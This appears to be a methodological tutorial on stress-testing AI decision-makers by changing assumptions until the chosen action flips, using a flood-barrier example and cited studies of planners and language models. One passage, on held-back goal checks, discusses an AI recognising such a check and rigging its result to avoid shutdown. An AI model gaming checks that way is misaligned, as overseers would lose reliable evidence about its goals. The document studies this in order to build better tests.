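# How to search for changed assumptions that flip an AI's decision

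## When a changed assumption changes an AI's decision

An AI system that chooses between courses of action relies on assumptions about its goals, such as how much it matters to avoid flood damage, and about the world, such as how likely a storm surge is tonight. Both kinds can be wrong, and the people who run the system often know the right value only to within a wide range. A stress test varies these assumptions to find changes that make the system choose differently. People have more reason to trust a choice that stays the same under every plausible change than one that reverses when a single probability moves by a percentage point. However, each test takes time or money, and some reversals appear only when several assumptions change together.

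### Options, parameters and the margin

A decision model consists of options and a rule for scoring them, and the AI takes the option with the highest score. An option's score, or utility, depends on parameters, each of which is an assumption that a tester can vary. A goal parameter sets what the AI should value, and a world-state parameter sets how the world is. When outcomes are uncertain, the score is usually expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The baseline is the best-guess setting of all the parameters, and a perturbation moves one or more parameters away from the baseline. The number of parameters that the tester varies is the dimension, written d.

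In symbols, let x be a setting of all d parameters and U(a; x) the score of option a at that setting. Let a₀ be the option that the AI chooses at the baseline. The margin at x is

M(x) = U(a₀; x) − U(best rival; x)

where the best rival is whichever other option scores highest at x. A flip is a perturbation with M(x) below 0: another option now beats a₀, and the AI takes it. The option a₀ stays fixed while x moves. If one put the winner at x into the first term instead, the margin could never fall below zero and no flip would ever show.

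The AI's choice depends only on the sign of the margin, so a large change in the assumptions isn't necessarily dangerous. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) makes the same point about predicted hazards. An error that moves a probability across the decision threshold changes the action, while a larger error that doesn't cross it may change nothing.

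### The flood barrier

Suppose an AI runs a flood barrier and can either wait or close it. A surge does 100 units of damage if the barrier is open. Closing it prevents this damage but costs C whether or not a surge comes. The AI uses a surge probability p, which is a world-state parameter, and a weight w on flood damage, which is a goal parameter. Waiting scores −100wp, the weighted damage multiplied by the probability of a surge, and closing scores −C. The margin of waiting over closing is therefore M = C − 100wp, and the AI waits unless 100wp exceeds C.

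At the baseline, w = 1 and p = 0.05, so the weighted expected damage is 5. The tester thinks w could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.8 and p anywhere from 0.01 to 0.09. The example has two versions, one with a closing cost of 10 and one with 14.

| Setting | w | p | Weighted expected damage | Margin, cost 10 | Margin, cost 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 0.05 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Raise w alone | 1.8 | 0.05 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
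| Raise p alone | 1 | 0.09 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Raise both | 1.8 | 0.09 | 16.2 | −6.2 (flip) | −2.2 (flip) |

Neither parameter can flip the decision on its own. With p at 0.05, w would have to exceed 2 in the cheaper version and 2.8 in the more expensive one, but its range only goes up to 1.8. With w at 1, p would have to exceed 0.10 in the cheaper version and 0.14 in the more expensive one, but its range only goes up to 0.09.

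A tester could foresee the joint flip more easily at a cost of 10 than at a cost of 14. Each change alone adds 4 to the baseline's 5, so adding the two effects predicts 13 for the pair. The true figure is 16.2. The extra 3.2 is an interaction, the part of a joint change's effect that the separate effects do not add up to. The predicted 13 is already above a cost of 10, so addition is enough to predict that flip. It is below 14, so the flip at that cost happens only because of the interaction. Flips also fill less of the rectangle of possible w and p values at a cost of 14, about 1.2% compared with about 11% at a cost of 10.

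The model has eight more parameters, such as the water temperature and the weight on noise from the gates, and none of them affects the choice. The tester does not know this and has to assume that any of the ten could affect it, so d = 10.

Real barriers run on similar rules. Dale, Ji and colleagues (2013) developed decision methods for England's Environment Agency in *Applying probabilistic flood forecasting in flood incident management*. Their most detailed method closes a barrier if the average damage avoided across a set of forecasts exceeds the cost of closing it. In their example for the Colne Barrier, 9 of 24 forecasts put the water above the level at which damage starts. The average damage avoided was £101,144 and closing the barrier cost £4,000, so the decision would still be to close even if the damage estimate were 25 times too high.

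Another example from Dale and colleagues has a much smaller margin. An action costs £100,000 and would avoid £500,000 of damage, so it pays once the flood probability passes 20%. If 5 of 24 forecasts show a flood, the probability is 21% and the recommendation is to act, by a margin of roughly £4,000. Removing one of those five forecasts flips the recommendation. In such marginal cases, Dale and colleagues advise the duty officer to look carefully at factors the calculation leaves out, such as a run of recent false alarms.

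Some barriers already close automatically in response to a forecast. The Maeslant Barrier near Rotterdam does so when the predicted water level there passes three metres above the Dutch reference level, though staff stand by to intervene, according to *Maeslant Barrier*, a page from Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch public-works agency.

### Thin margins and frequent flips

Flips are likely to cluster where the margin between options is small. Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026) report a result consistent with this in *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*. They study a program that must pick a treatment for each patient and can first request more data, one case at a time. An existing method requests the case that should most reduce uncertainty about which treatment is best. Their method requests the case that should most reduce uncertainty about which treatment has the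 best worst-case outcome, assuming that some input, such as a cholesterol reading, may be off by up to a set amount.

The main simulated test had three treatments and 500 test patients. One treatment's payoff varied smoothly with the input, and the other two had jagged payoffs. After each new piece of data, the researchers measured the share of patients whose chosen treatment had just changed, which they called the decision flip rate. The existing method had the higher flip rate, especially in the early and middle stages. Its choices also did worse when the researchers shifted the input, both on average and in the worst cases. They conclude that the existing method tends to commit to choices with "narrow utility margins".

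That reading is reasonable, but it is an inference from their observation that frequent flips and poor worst-case results went together. Their flip rate also compares each choice with the one just before it, after new data has changed the program's beliefs. A stress test instead compares each choice with a fixed baseline, after the tester has changed the assumptions. The flip rate in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) is the share of items on which the decision differs between two versions of the input, which is closer to what a stress test needs.

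The robust method also had drawbacks. It was less accurate than the existing method on patients whose inputs had not been shifted, and it took 271 seconds to choose each new case, compared with 163. When Harikumar and colleagues set it to guard against very large shifts in body mass index, in real data on knee arthritis, it did worse than several simpler methods because it became too cautious to choose well.

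Factory data show more directly how flips are related to distance from a threshold. Manufacturers approve a production process when an index of its precision, estimated from a sample of parts, passes a threshold such as 1.33. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) covers 880 measured characteristics. The flip rate was zero for at least half of them and above 20% for about 8%. Flips were most common close to 1.33 and became negligible about 0.5 away from it.

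How easily a changed assumption flips the decision depends on both the size of the margin and how fast it falls as a parameter moves. In the flood example, raising p by 0.01 reduces the margin by 1 when w is 1, and by 1.8 when w is 1.8.

### When the tester can see the margin, and when not

A run is one evaluation of the AI's decision at one setting of the parameters. We measure the effort of a search by the number of runs it takes. How much a tester learns from a run depends on whether they can see the margin.

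The effect of a changed assumption is visible when the AI's decision model is explicit. The AI is then a planner, a program that computes its actions from a reward function and from transition probabilities, the chances that an action leads from one state of the world to another. *First-order sensitivity of the optimal value in a Markov decision model* (2019) formally defines such a model by its actions, transition function, admissible strategies and reward functions. The tester can change the rewards or the probabilities, recompute, and see the score of every option. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) addresses a closely related question, explaining a plan by looking for changes to the planning problem that would produce a given course of action.

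A tester can change a language-model agent's assumptions only through the agent's instructions and the scenario it reads, and can see only what the agent chooses. For example, *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) includes prompts that describe a case, state the relative rewards for being right about ACT and right about HOLD, and ask for a probability and a decision. The case description sets the world-state parameters, and the sentence about rewards sets the goal parameter.

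If the tester raises only w in the flood example, with the cost at 10, a planner's margin drops from 5 to 1. The tester learns that w matters and that a flip is near. A language-model agent still answers "wait", so the tester can't tell this run from one that changed something irrelevant, such as the water temperature.

Safety engineers similarly distinguish white-box methods, which use knowledge of a system's internals, from black-box methods, which only feed it inputs and record what comes out. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes falsification, the search for a disturbance that makes a system violate its specification. Some of these searches use a robustness score that behaves like the margin: a small positive value means that the system came close to a violation, and a negative value means that it committed one. However,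 a black-box test of a simulated car can still measure a graded signal, such as the car's smallest distance from another vehicle, whereas a language-model agent's choice alone provides no such signal. Also, unlike a violation, a flip need not be a failure. Closing the barrier is the right decision if w really is 1.8 and p really is 0.09.

With a language model there is a further worry, which is whether it acts on the assumptions that the tester writes into the prompt. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, tested this on emergency triage. They asked each model how likely a patient was to need emergency care, and in a separate query whether to send the patient to hospital. Then they repeated the second query with a stated cost ratio, from a missed emergency counting a hundredth as much as a needless referral to it counting a hundred times as much.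 In theory the ratio fixes a break-even probability: the cost of a needless referral divided by the sum of the two error costs. At ten to one, the model should refer anyone with more than about a one in eleven chance of needing emergency care. (The barrier's threshold, C/(100w), is the same formula, because a missed surge costs 100w less the C that waiting saved.)

Each model's decisions across 1,248 case variants showed which ratio it was acting on. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed the stated ratio closely over most of the range. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models with reasoning switched off hardly changed their ratio. Two Claude models shifted in the right direction, but by less than the prompt specified, especially at the extremes.

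Other experiments also found that this depends on the model. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, stated the same trade-off as a probability threshold, as a pair of error costs and as a bet. Of the three models whose thresholds they plotted, the strongest came closest to the instructed threshold each time, while the weaker ones shifted with the wording. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), the stated threshold rose by 0.40, but the thresholds that two families of open models acted on rose by only 0.07 to 0.31, and those of a third family fell. So when an agent keeps its choice after a change to the prompt, the change may have been too small to overcome the margin, or the model may have barely responded to it.

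A tester can also make the opposite mistake, because a rewritten prompt can change the decision without changing any assumption. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports an insider-trading scenario in which only surface details varied, such as the names of the company and the tools. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, broke the rules in 0% of samples under some company names and in 88.7% under another variant. In *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), by contrast, changes to the narrative around approve-or-deny decisions flipped 194 of 6,734 pairs, or 2.9%. Because these rates differ so much, a tester can't rely on an error rate from another task and has to try some harmless rewordings on the agent being tested.

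A tester can estimate a language model's margin by asking separately for the probability, as Yamin and colleagues did, and comparing this estimate of the agent's p with the break-even value. Smolin and Wilder found that for the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Asking for it takes an extra query, and the answer is less useful for weaker models.

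### Three ways to search

One-at-a-time testing changes a single parameter from the baseline, then resets it before changing the next. A chain makes a sequence of changes, each starting from the setting the last one reached. A space-filling design spreads its test points evenly across the full ranges of all the parameters. In the flood barrier case, these methods differ in how often, if ever, they set w and p high in the same run.

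## Choosing which goals and facts to vary, and how far

All three methods search only the space the tester defines beforehand. If the tester had capped the weight on flood damage at 1.5 instead of 1.8, there would have been no flips to find for the barrier with a closing cost of 14.

### Setting up the search

The tester starts by listing the parameters. For an explicit decision model, these are all the numbers in the scoring rule. For a language-model agent, they are all the statements of value and all the facts in the instructions and the scenario. Doubtful parameters should stay on the list, because the tester can't find a flip that depends on a parameter that is never varied. Each one adds to d, though, and so to the computation the search requires.

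Every parameter then needs a range or a distribution. A range is enough to find out whether a flip exists, but to estimate how likely a flip is, the tester also has to decide how likely the different values are. The 1.2% figure for the barrier with a closing cost of 14, for instance, is based on the assumption that all values of w and p within their ranges are equally likely. Past forecasts and outcomes can supply a range for p. Ranges for goal parameters are harder to justify, since nobody can look up the right weight on flood damage.

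The third step is to rule out combinations that can't occur. The probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes have to sum to one, so raising one means lowering others. A high chance of a storm surge is inconsistent with calm air and a low tide. If the tester writes such rules in a form that a program can check, the program can reject impossible settings before they use up any runs.

The tester then marks which changes should alter the decision and which should not. With w at 1.8 and p at 0.09, the barrier should close at either cost. Colder water should make no difference. These marks record what the tester thinks a good decision-maker would do, which may differ from what the AI does. Without them, an AI that ignored its inputs and always waited would get a perfect score in a search that only counts flips.

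Finally, the tester should fix the flip criterion before seeing any results. For a planner, the criterion is a margin below zero plus a rule for ties. A language-model agent may answer "close at ten if the forecast holds", or ask for another forecast. A tester who decides afterwards whether such answers count as closing can change the number of flips counted in the same runs.

### Why goals and facts interact

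The interaction in the barrier example comes from the form of expected utility, and any model of that form can have it. Suppose there are g goal parameters, w₁ to w_g, each a weight on one kind of outcome, such as flood damage or delays to ships. Suppose there are also s world-state parameters, p₁ to p_s, each the probability of one event. Let xᵢⱼ(a) be the value, before weighting, of outcome i if the AI takes option a and event j happens. The expected utility of a is then

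U(a) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ pⱼ xᵢⱼ(a)

This is bilinear: with the probabilities fixed it is linear in the weights, and with the weights fixed it is linear in the probabilities. The margin of a₀ over one particular rival b has the same form, with Dᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ(a₀) − xᵢⱼ(b) in place of xᵢⱼ(a). If the weights change by Δwᵢ and the probabilities by Δpⱼ, the margin changes by

ΔM = Σᵢ Σⱼ Dᵢⱼ (Δwᵢ pⱼ + wᵢ Δpⱼ + Δwᵢ Δpⱼ)

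The first term is the effect of changing only the goals, the second is the effect of changing only the facts, and the third is their interaction. In the barrier model, D is −100, the damage from waiting through a surge. (The closing cost is constant, so it does not affect the change.) Raising w by 0.8 and p by 0.04 gives −4 from the weight, −4 from the probability and −3.2 from the interaction, which is the extra 3.2 found earlier.

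There are g × s possible products of this kind. If four of the barrier's ten parameters are goal parameters and six are world-state parameters, there are 24, all but one of them zero. Suppose one team varies the goals with the facts at their baseline, and another varies the facts with the goals at their baseline. In every run, either all the Δwᵢ or all the Δpⱼ are zero, so the third term is zero and the teams miss all 24 products, however many runs they make. Detecting them requires varying goals and facts in the same run.

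The same structure holds for larger models. Borgonovo and Tonoli (2014), in *Decision-network polynomials and the sensitivity of decision-support models*, showed that in decision trees, influence diagrams and decision networks, the expected utility of each strategy is multilinear in the probabilities and utilities, meaning that it changes linearly when one of them varies and the rest are held fixed. World-state parameters can therefore multiply each other as well, as when a surge matters more if a gate is likely to jam, while two weights on separate outcomes only add. The score of the best available strategy has a kink wherever the decision-maker is indifferent between two strategies, which is where a flip begins.

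When parameters vary independently between fixed limits, a multilinear margin is smallest at a corner, where every parameter is at one end of its range. If the decision doesn't flip at any corner, it doesn't flip anywhere inside the ranges. Whether a flip exists to be found therefore depends entirely on where the tester sets the ends of the ranges. This rule can fail in models with curved relationships, or when ruling out impossible combinations removes a corner. A language model may not follow it at all, since it need not multiply anything.

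### Plausible goals from a written reward

Alternative goals can be derived from the goal the designers wrote down. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed treating a written reward function as evidence about the intended one. Designers usually write a reward with certain situations in mind and check that it produces good behaviour there. The written reward may be badly wrong in situations they never considered.

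Hadfield-Menell and colleagues begin with a model of the designer. The probability that a designer writes a particular reward, given the one they intend, is proportional to exp(βV). Here V is the average intended reward that an agent would earn in the training environment by following the written reward, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible intended reward, given the written one. The normalising constant is hard to compute because it sums over every reward the designer might have written and requires solving a planning problem for each. They approximated it either by summing over a random sample of rewards or by treating the written reward as if the designer had demonstrated good behaviour β times.

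*Inverse Reward Design* tested its method in Lavaland, a grid on which a robot travels to a target over dirt or grass. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps also had 5% lava, which the designer had forgotten about. A robot that followed the written reward literally often drove into the lava. The inference left the weight on lava undetermined, because every value of that weight produces the same behaviour on a map without lava. A robot that sampled rewards from the inferred distribution and planned for the worst of them mostly avoided the lava. In another version, two sensors agreed about the terrain during training and disagreed about lava. The robot could not infer which sensor the designer had meant it to rely on, so it preferred a target on which both agreed.

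In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. The method still helped when the reward was a linear function of those numbers. All the robots did much worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, partly because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as target.

A tester can use the same reasoning to set a range. Suppose the barrier's designers wrote w = 1, with a closing cost of 10, then checked the AI's decisions on past nights and approved of them all. The surge probability was never above 5.6% on nights when the AI waited and never below 50% on nights when it closed the barrier. Any weight between about 0.2 and 1.8 would have produced the same decisions, so the designers' approval supports w = 1 no better than w = 1.7. If they had also approved of closing on a night with a 20% chance of a surge, the bottom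 of the range would rise to 0.5.

*Inverse Reward Design* has limits that also apply to a stress test. Its rewards are weighted sums of known features, and the method can't recover an intended reward that its starting set doesn't contain. It also assumes that designers make a simple kind of error, with no systematic bias. Sampling works less well when several weights matter at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that planning was much more robust when the robot took the worst sampled reward separately at each step, rather than one worst reward for the whole route. They explain that with one reward for the whole route, a single sample would have to be bad for every type of terrain. A tester who draws a few dozen goal settings faces the same problem, since few settings will be extreme in two or three weights at once.

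*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also models the true reward as a random variable, but assumes that the written reward carries no information about the environment once the true reward is known. This is simpler, but it drops the link between the situations the designers checked and the weights they left undetermined, and that link is the most useful part here.

A tester can also ask the designers about new scenarios. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) used the distribution over intended rewards to choose the next driving scenario to show a designer, picking the one whose answer should reduce the uncertainty most. Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution designed rewards for a car merging into another lane. In new scenarios, the car broke fewer driving rules with the rewards they designed this way than with those they designed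 after seeing random scenarios or the most crowded ones. Some of the useful scenarios looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, where the current reward made the car crash. For the barrier, a tester would ask about nights with a surge probability between 5.6% and 50%, where the weights not yet ruled out lead to different decisions. He and Dragan warn that the method works best when the development scenarios include everything the system will meet. If deployment is drastically different, unexpected failures can still occur.

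### Goals held back from the planner

A second source of goals is whatever the designers want but leave out of the planner's objective. In *Detect Goodhart and shut down* (2025), Gillen, an alignment researcher, borrowed the idea from machine learning, where developers keep some data out of training and use it to check the trained model. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once someone optimises for it. Gillen suggests describing the desired outcome in many overlapping ways and giving the planner only some of the descriptions. If a plan also satisfies the withheld ones, it probably hasn't exploited a loophole.

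In Gillen's simplest example, an AI has to put hot coffee on someone's desk within five minutes. The held-back conditions include normal water and power use in the building, no loud noises, and the same number of people in the house. If a plan delivers the coffee but fails one of these conditions, that suggests the goal is missing something. But if developers keep adjusting the goal until the plan passes, they are in effect training on the check, and passing it is then little evidence that the goal is complete.

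Each held-back condition can also serve as a goal parameter with a baseline weight of zero. For example, a flood barrier planner that counts only flood damage and the cost of closing might close the barrier on a night when ships are waiting to get in. Raising the weight on shipping delays above zero would show whether the decision depends on leaving them out.

Gillen raises the main objection, which is that a planner that knows about the check can treat it as an obstacle and look for a plan that gets past it. Gillen responds by changing the AI's goal to "pursue g if g is correctly specified, otherwise shut down". The only evidence on whether g is correctly specified is whether a plan made purely to achieve g, by a planner that expects no check, would satisfy the held-back conditions. The AI needs the true answer to achieve its new goal, so it gains nothing from rigging the result, much as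 a patient gains nothing from rigging a medical test. As a safeguard, Gillen would make shutting down worth more than pursuing g, so that an AI that did rig the result would rig it towards shutdown.

The reply depends on running the planner without letting it learn that a check exists, which Gillen considers feasible but the post doesn't demonstrate. In the comments, one reader argued that an AI that prefers some plan to shutting down still has a reason to help that plan pass. Gillen answered that the conditional goal makes the true result useful to the AI even if g is badly specified, and they didn't settle the disagreement. Another commenter pointed out that some held-back conditions may only describe how people expect the job to be done, in which case the check would reject clever solutions that nobody minds. The condition that the AI use the kitchen kettle looks like one of these. A stress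 tester should likewise give a weight only to things people want.

The objection matters for agents that can recognise a test, but it is weak for a simple planner like the barrier's, which has no model of its testers.

### Goals inferred from behaviour

When there is no written reward, the tester has to infer the goals from what a person or a model does. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, did this for a language model trained to be less toxic. They paired its text with text from the original model and looked for reward weights under which the less toxic model's text scored higher. Many sets of weights fit, so they kept a probability distribution over them. The distribution should narrow as more pairs come in, and they treat any widening as a warning that the data conflict or the reward model is wrong. When they trained the original model on the average inferred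 reward, toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward.

Inferring an AI's goals from its behaviour requires a model of how goals lead to behaviour, and small errors in that model can matter a great deal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied methods that infer a reward from an agent's choices. These methods usually assume that the agent is optimal, or optimal with some random noise, and that it discounts later rewards at a known rate. Skalse and Abate proved that any error in the assumed discount rate or transition probabilities, however small, can make the inferred reward nearly unrelated to the true one. Their measure of distance between rewards runs from 0, when both rank all policies the same way, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. With either error, the inferred reward can't be guaranteed to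 be closer than 0.5 to the true one, and almost any two rewards are about that far apart.

Their explanation uses three states. An agent can go from the first to the last directly or make a detour through the middle one. If the direct route gives a reward of 1, and the detour gives 0 on its first step and 2 on its second, an agent that multiplies the second step's reward by 0.95, because it comes later, values the detour at 1.9 and takes it. If the detour's rewards are instead −95 and 102, its value is still 1.9, so the agent behaves the same way, and an observer couldn't tell the two reward functions apart. With a factor of 0.94, however, the detour is worth 1.88 under the first reward function and only 0.88 under the second, so a planner that had learned the second would take the direct route.

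These are worst cases. A tester could reasonably exclude rewards of −95 and 102 that almost cancel, since they would make an odd goal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly argues that if the true reward is probably simple and the method looks for simple rewards, the inferred reward may be close to the true one with high probability, provided that the inference is robust within that simpler set.

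Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They too could construct tiny errors in the model of the person that ruined the inference, but only if the person deviated from the model at exactly the actions in the data. They proved that, under a smoothness condition on behaviour, the expected squared error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. In grid mazes and a lunar-landing game, with simulated biases and data from ten people, more accurate models of the person led to more accurate inferred rewards.

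The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify a single reward, whereas Skalse and Abate's results on discounting and transitions depend on rewards that the data can't distinguish. Hong and colleagues' experiments also had only one unknown number each, such as the position of the landing pad. A tester inferring a single weight can probably base the width of its range on the likely error in the behavioural model. When there are many unknown rewards spread over time, those experiments don't justify a range of 10% either side of the estimate. It is better then to repeat the inference with several plausible discount rates and world models, and to set ranges that cover all the answers.

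Some errors matter less. Skalse and Abate note that a wrong assumption about how randomly the person acts doesn't change the ranking of policies, and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that it only rescales the reward. This rescaling is harmless if the whole reward comes from the same inference. But if the tester infers w from behaviour and then weighs it against a closing cost in pounds, rescaling w moves the threshold and can flip the decision.

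### Turning a parameter into text

With a language-model agent, the tester has to put w and p into words. A world-state parameter might become "The forecast puts the chance of a surge tonight at 5%", and a goal parameter "Count each pound of flood damage as one pound of closing cost". Numbers are better than phrases like "very important" because the tester can't work out the right decision from such phrases.

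Researchers have made such edits with both language models and fixed templates. In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026), GPT-4 changed one or two settings in a written request to a mobile network, such as the number of users, and kept the rest identical. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) used templates that multiplied a number in a maths problem by 0.5, 2 or 3, or deleted one piece of evidence at a time. Templates are predictable, but the one that multiplied numbers changed only the first occurrence. If the barrier scenario mentions the surge probability twice, this kind of edit leaves two conflicting values in the text.

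A goal sentence can also give away the answer. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested whether language models reproduce classic psychological effects such as conformity, and varied the personality assigned in the prompt. One description included valuing "group harmony highly", and the researchers acknowledge that such wording overlaps with several of the outcomes they measured. "Play it safe and keep the water out" would create the same problem in the barrier test, because it practically tells the agent to close the barrier.

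Even a careful edit changes the wording as well as the parameter, and wording alone flips some models' decisions. The tester therefore needs control scenarios that change only the wording. If rewording flips the decision about as often as raising p does, the tester has no evidence that p was responsible.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, used controls of this kind in Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. Their system stores the content of each statement separately from its wording, so they could rewrite only the wording and replay that day of the game. One control used a neutral paraphrase. Another replayed the day with no rewriting, and 14.2% of the other players' votes still changed. A barrier test should likewise repeat the original text to measure the agent's randomness, and reword it neutrally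 to measure the additional effect of wording.

The rewordings must be checked to confirm that they keep the meaning. Li and colleagues used fixed rules to confirm that player numbers, roles and actions survived, then asked a second model whether the recommended action and the reasons had stayed the same. These checks were not always enough. When they rewrote statements as indirect hints, two human reviewers agreed that the meaning had survived in only 8% of cases, though the reviewers often disagreed with each other. Plainer edits keep the meaning more reliably. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), reviewers checked 100 altered dilemmas and found the central conflict intact in all of them. Of these, 94 passed every check, including that nothing else had changed.

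Paraphrases used as controls also have to differ enough from the original. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) reports that a model asked for a paraphrase tends to repeat the question almost word for word, which makes the control useless, so the researchers had to ask for as little overlap as possible. Using several wordings is safer than using one, and *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) rotated three for each type of request. When its researchers tried entirely new wordings, a program that matched requests to steps in the task failed on some that the model interpreted correctly. A tester who uses a program to sort answers into "wait" and "close" should therefore try it on unusual phrasings too. A clean result covers only the kind of rewording tested, as *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) notes about its own check on 262 rewritten prompts.

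### Signs of a bad set-up

A search that finds no flips may have used ranges that are too narrow. The tester can check this by widening them slightly. With w capped at 1.5 and p at 0.09, the barrier with a closing cost of 14 has a margin of 0.5 at its worst corner. Raising the cap on w by a tenth, to 1.65, takes the margin to −0.85, which flips the decision. If so small a change in the cap alters the result, the tester should go back to the evidence for the cap.

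Treating related parameters as independent is harder to notice, because the search runs normally and gives a believable number. Suppose the authority cares more about flood damage in winter, when families are harder to rehouse, and surges are also more likely in winter. If w and p rise exactly in step across their ranges, 7.9% of settings flip at a cost of 14, compared with 1.2% if they vary independently. If one falls as the other rises, none flip. A tester can check for this mistake by comparing the test points with records of past nights. The test points are wrong if w and p were usually high together in the records but rarely are in the test.

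The opposite problem is a flip that requires a combination of assumptions that can't occur together. Suppose the town always evacuates when the surge probability passes 7%, and that with nobody at home the weight on flood damage can't exceed 1.2. The highest possible weighted damage is then 12.6, at w = 1.8 and p = 0.07. Flips remain at a closing cost of 10, but every flip at a cost of 14 disappears. The tester can't learn this from the numbers alone, and has to describe each flip as a night that might happen and ask the people who run the barrier whether it could.

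Flips caused by changes that the tester marked as irrelevant need the same scrutiny. If the AI closes the barrier because the water is colder, it may have made a mistake, or cold water may make the gates close more slowly, in which case the mark was wrong. The tester should keep the original mark on record and add the correction beside it, because marks changed to fit the results can't show that the AI made a mistake.

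## Changing one assumption at a time

One-at-a-time testing resets each parameter before changing the next. If the tester tries both ends of every range, it takes two runs per parameter plus one for the baseline, or 2d + 1 runs for d parameters. That is 21 runs for the flood barrier's ten parameters, and it would be 41 for twenty. Running every combination of low and high ends would take 1,024 runs for ten parameters and over a million for twenty.

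The AI waits in all 21 runs, whether closing costs 10 or 14. More runs wouldn't help, because changing w or p alone doesn't flip the decision at any value in its range. A tester could try a hundred values of every parameter, for 1,001 runs, and the AI would still wait each time.

Someone testing a planner could at least pick out w and p from the shrinking margin. Someone testing a language-model agent would see only 21 identical answers, and could easily report that the decision holds across the ranges, even though about 11% of settings flip it at a cost of 10.

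### How little of the space single changes reach

Andrea Saltelli and Paola Annoni gave a geometric proof of this weakness in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010). Rescale every parameter to run from −1 to 1, with the baseline at 0. The possible settings then form a box, and each one-at-a-time test point differs from the centre in one direction only, by at most 1. All the test points therefore lie inside the ball that touches each face of the box at its middle. The ball's share of the box is

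π^(d/2) / (2^d · Γ(d/2 + 1))

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With three parameters the ball fills 52% of the box, and with ten it fills 0.25%. Nearly all the rest lies out towards the corners. The middle of a face is always 1 away from the baseline, but a corner is √d away, or about 3.2 with ten parameters.

Even the ball overstates how much of the box the method covers, because the test points lie only on the axes. The smallest shape without dents that contains them all is a diamond in two dimensions and an octahedron in three, and in d dimensions it fills 1/d! of the box.

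| Parameters varied | Share of box inside the ball | Share spanned by the test points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 50% |
| 3 | 52% | 17% |
| 5 | 16% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 0.00003% |

Whether the barrier decision flips depends only on w and p, so a square can show where the flips are. At a closing cost of 10, the weighted damage inside the diamond is at most 9.8, and the flips begin just beyond its edge. At a closing cost of 14, the flips are further out. The weighted damage inside the circle is at most about 12.3, so every flip lies in the corner of the square outside the circle.

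These percentages measure how much room the tests leave for flips, which is different from the chance of missing one. At a cost of 14, flips fill 1.2% of the barrier's box whether the tester varies two parameters or all ten, since the other eight do nothing. Over the same change, the ball shrinks from 79% of the box to 0.25%. If the separate effects simply add up, runs along the axes are enough to predict the result in every corner. The geometry does show that someone who has only made single changes has no direct evidence about the corners, so any claim about them rests on an assumption about how effects combine.

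Saltelli and Annoni called one-at-a-time testing the most popular form of sensitivity analysis in the literature, although statisticians already knew its shortcomings. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) cites earlier criticism that researchers who simulate societies with language-model agents rarely perform any sensitivity analysis.

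### Adding up the single effects

The method's main strength is that when two runs differ in only one parameter and a planner decides differently, that parameter is the cause. If raising p alone had flipped the decision about the barrier, the operators would know that a better surge forecast was worth paying for.

But the attribution holds only near the baseline. Raising w by 0.8 reduces the margin by 4 when p is 0.05 and by 7.2 when p is 0.09. A parameter can even look irrelevant because another is set to zero. If the planner gives shipping delays a weight of zero, changing the number of waiting ships from two to twenty has no effect, so a tester who undoes each change before making the next will never see that the number of ships can matter.

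From the same runs, a tester with access to the margin can estimate what all the changes would do together. Let Lᵢ be the most that changing parameter i alone can reduce the margin, or zero if no change to it reduces the margin. If the effects are additive, the smallest margin anywhere in the box is

M(baseline) − (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_d)

and a flip exists only if the losses add up to more than the baseline margin. This check takes no extra runs, provided each parameter does its worst at one end of its range.

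For the barrier, w and p can each reduce the margin by 4 and the other parameters can't reduce it at all, so the losses sum to 8. The third row of the table adds a version in which closing costs only 0.1. In that version the AI closes the barrier at the baseline, so the tester looks for changes that would make it wait.

| Closing cost | Choice at baseline | Baseline margin | Sum of worst losses | Predicted worst margin | True worst margin |
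|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Wait | 5 | 8 | −3 (flip) | −6.2 (flip) |
| 14 | Wait | 9 | 8 | 1 (no flip) | −2.2 (flip) |
| 0.1 | Close | 4.9 | 8 | −3.1 (flip) | 0.1 (no flip) |

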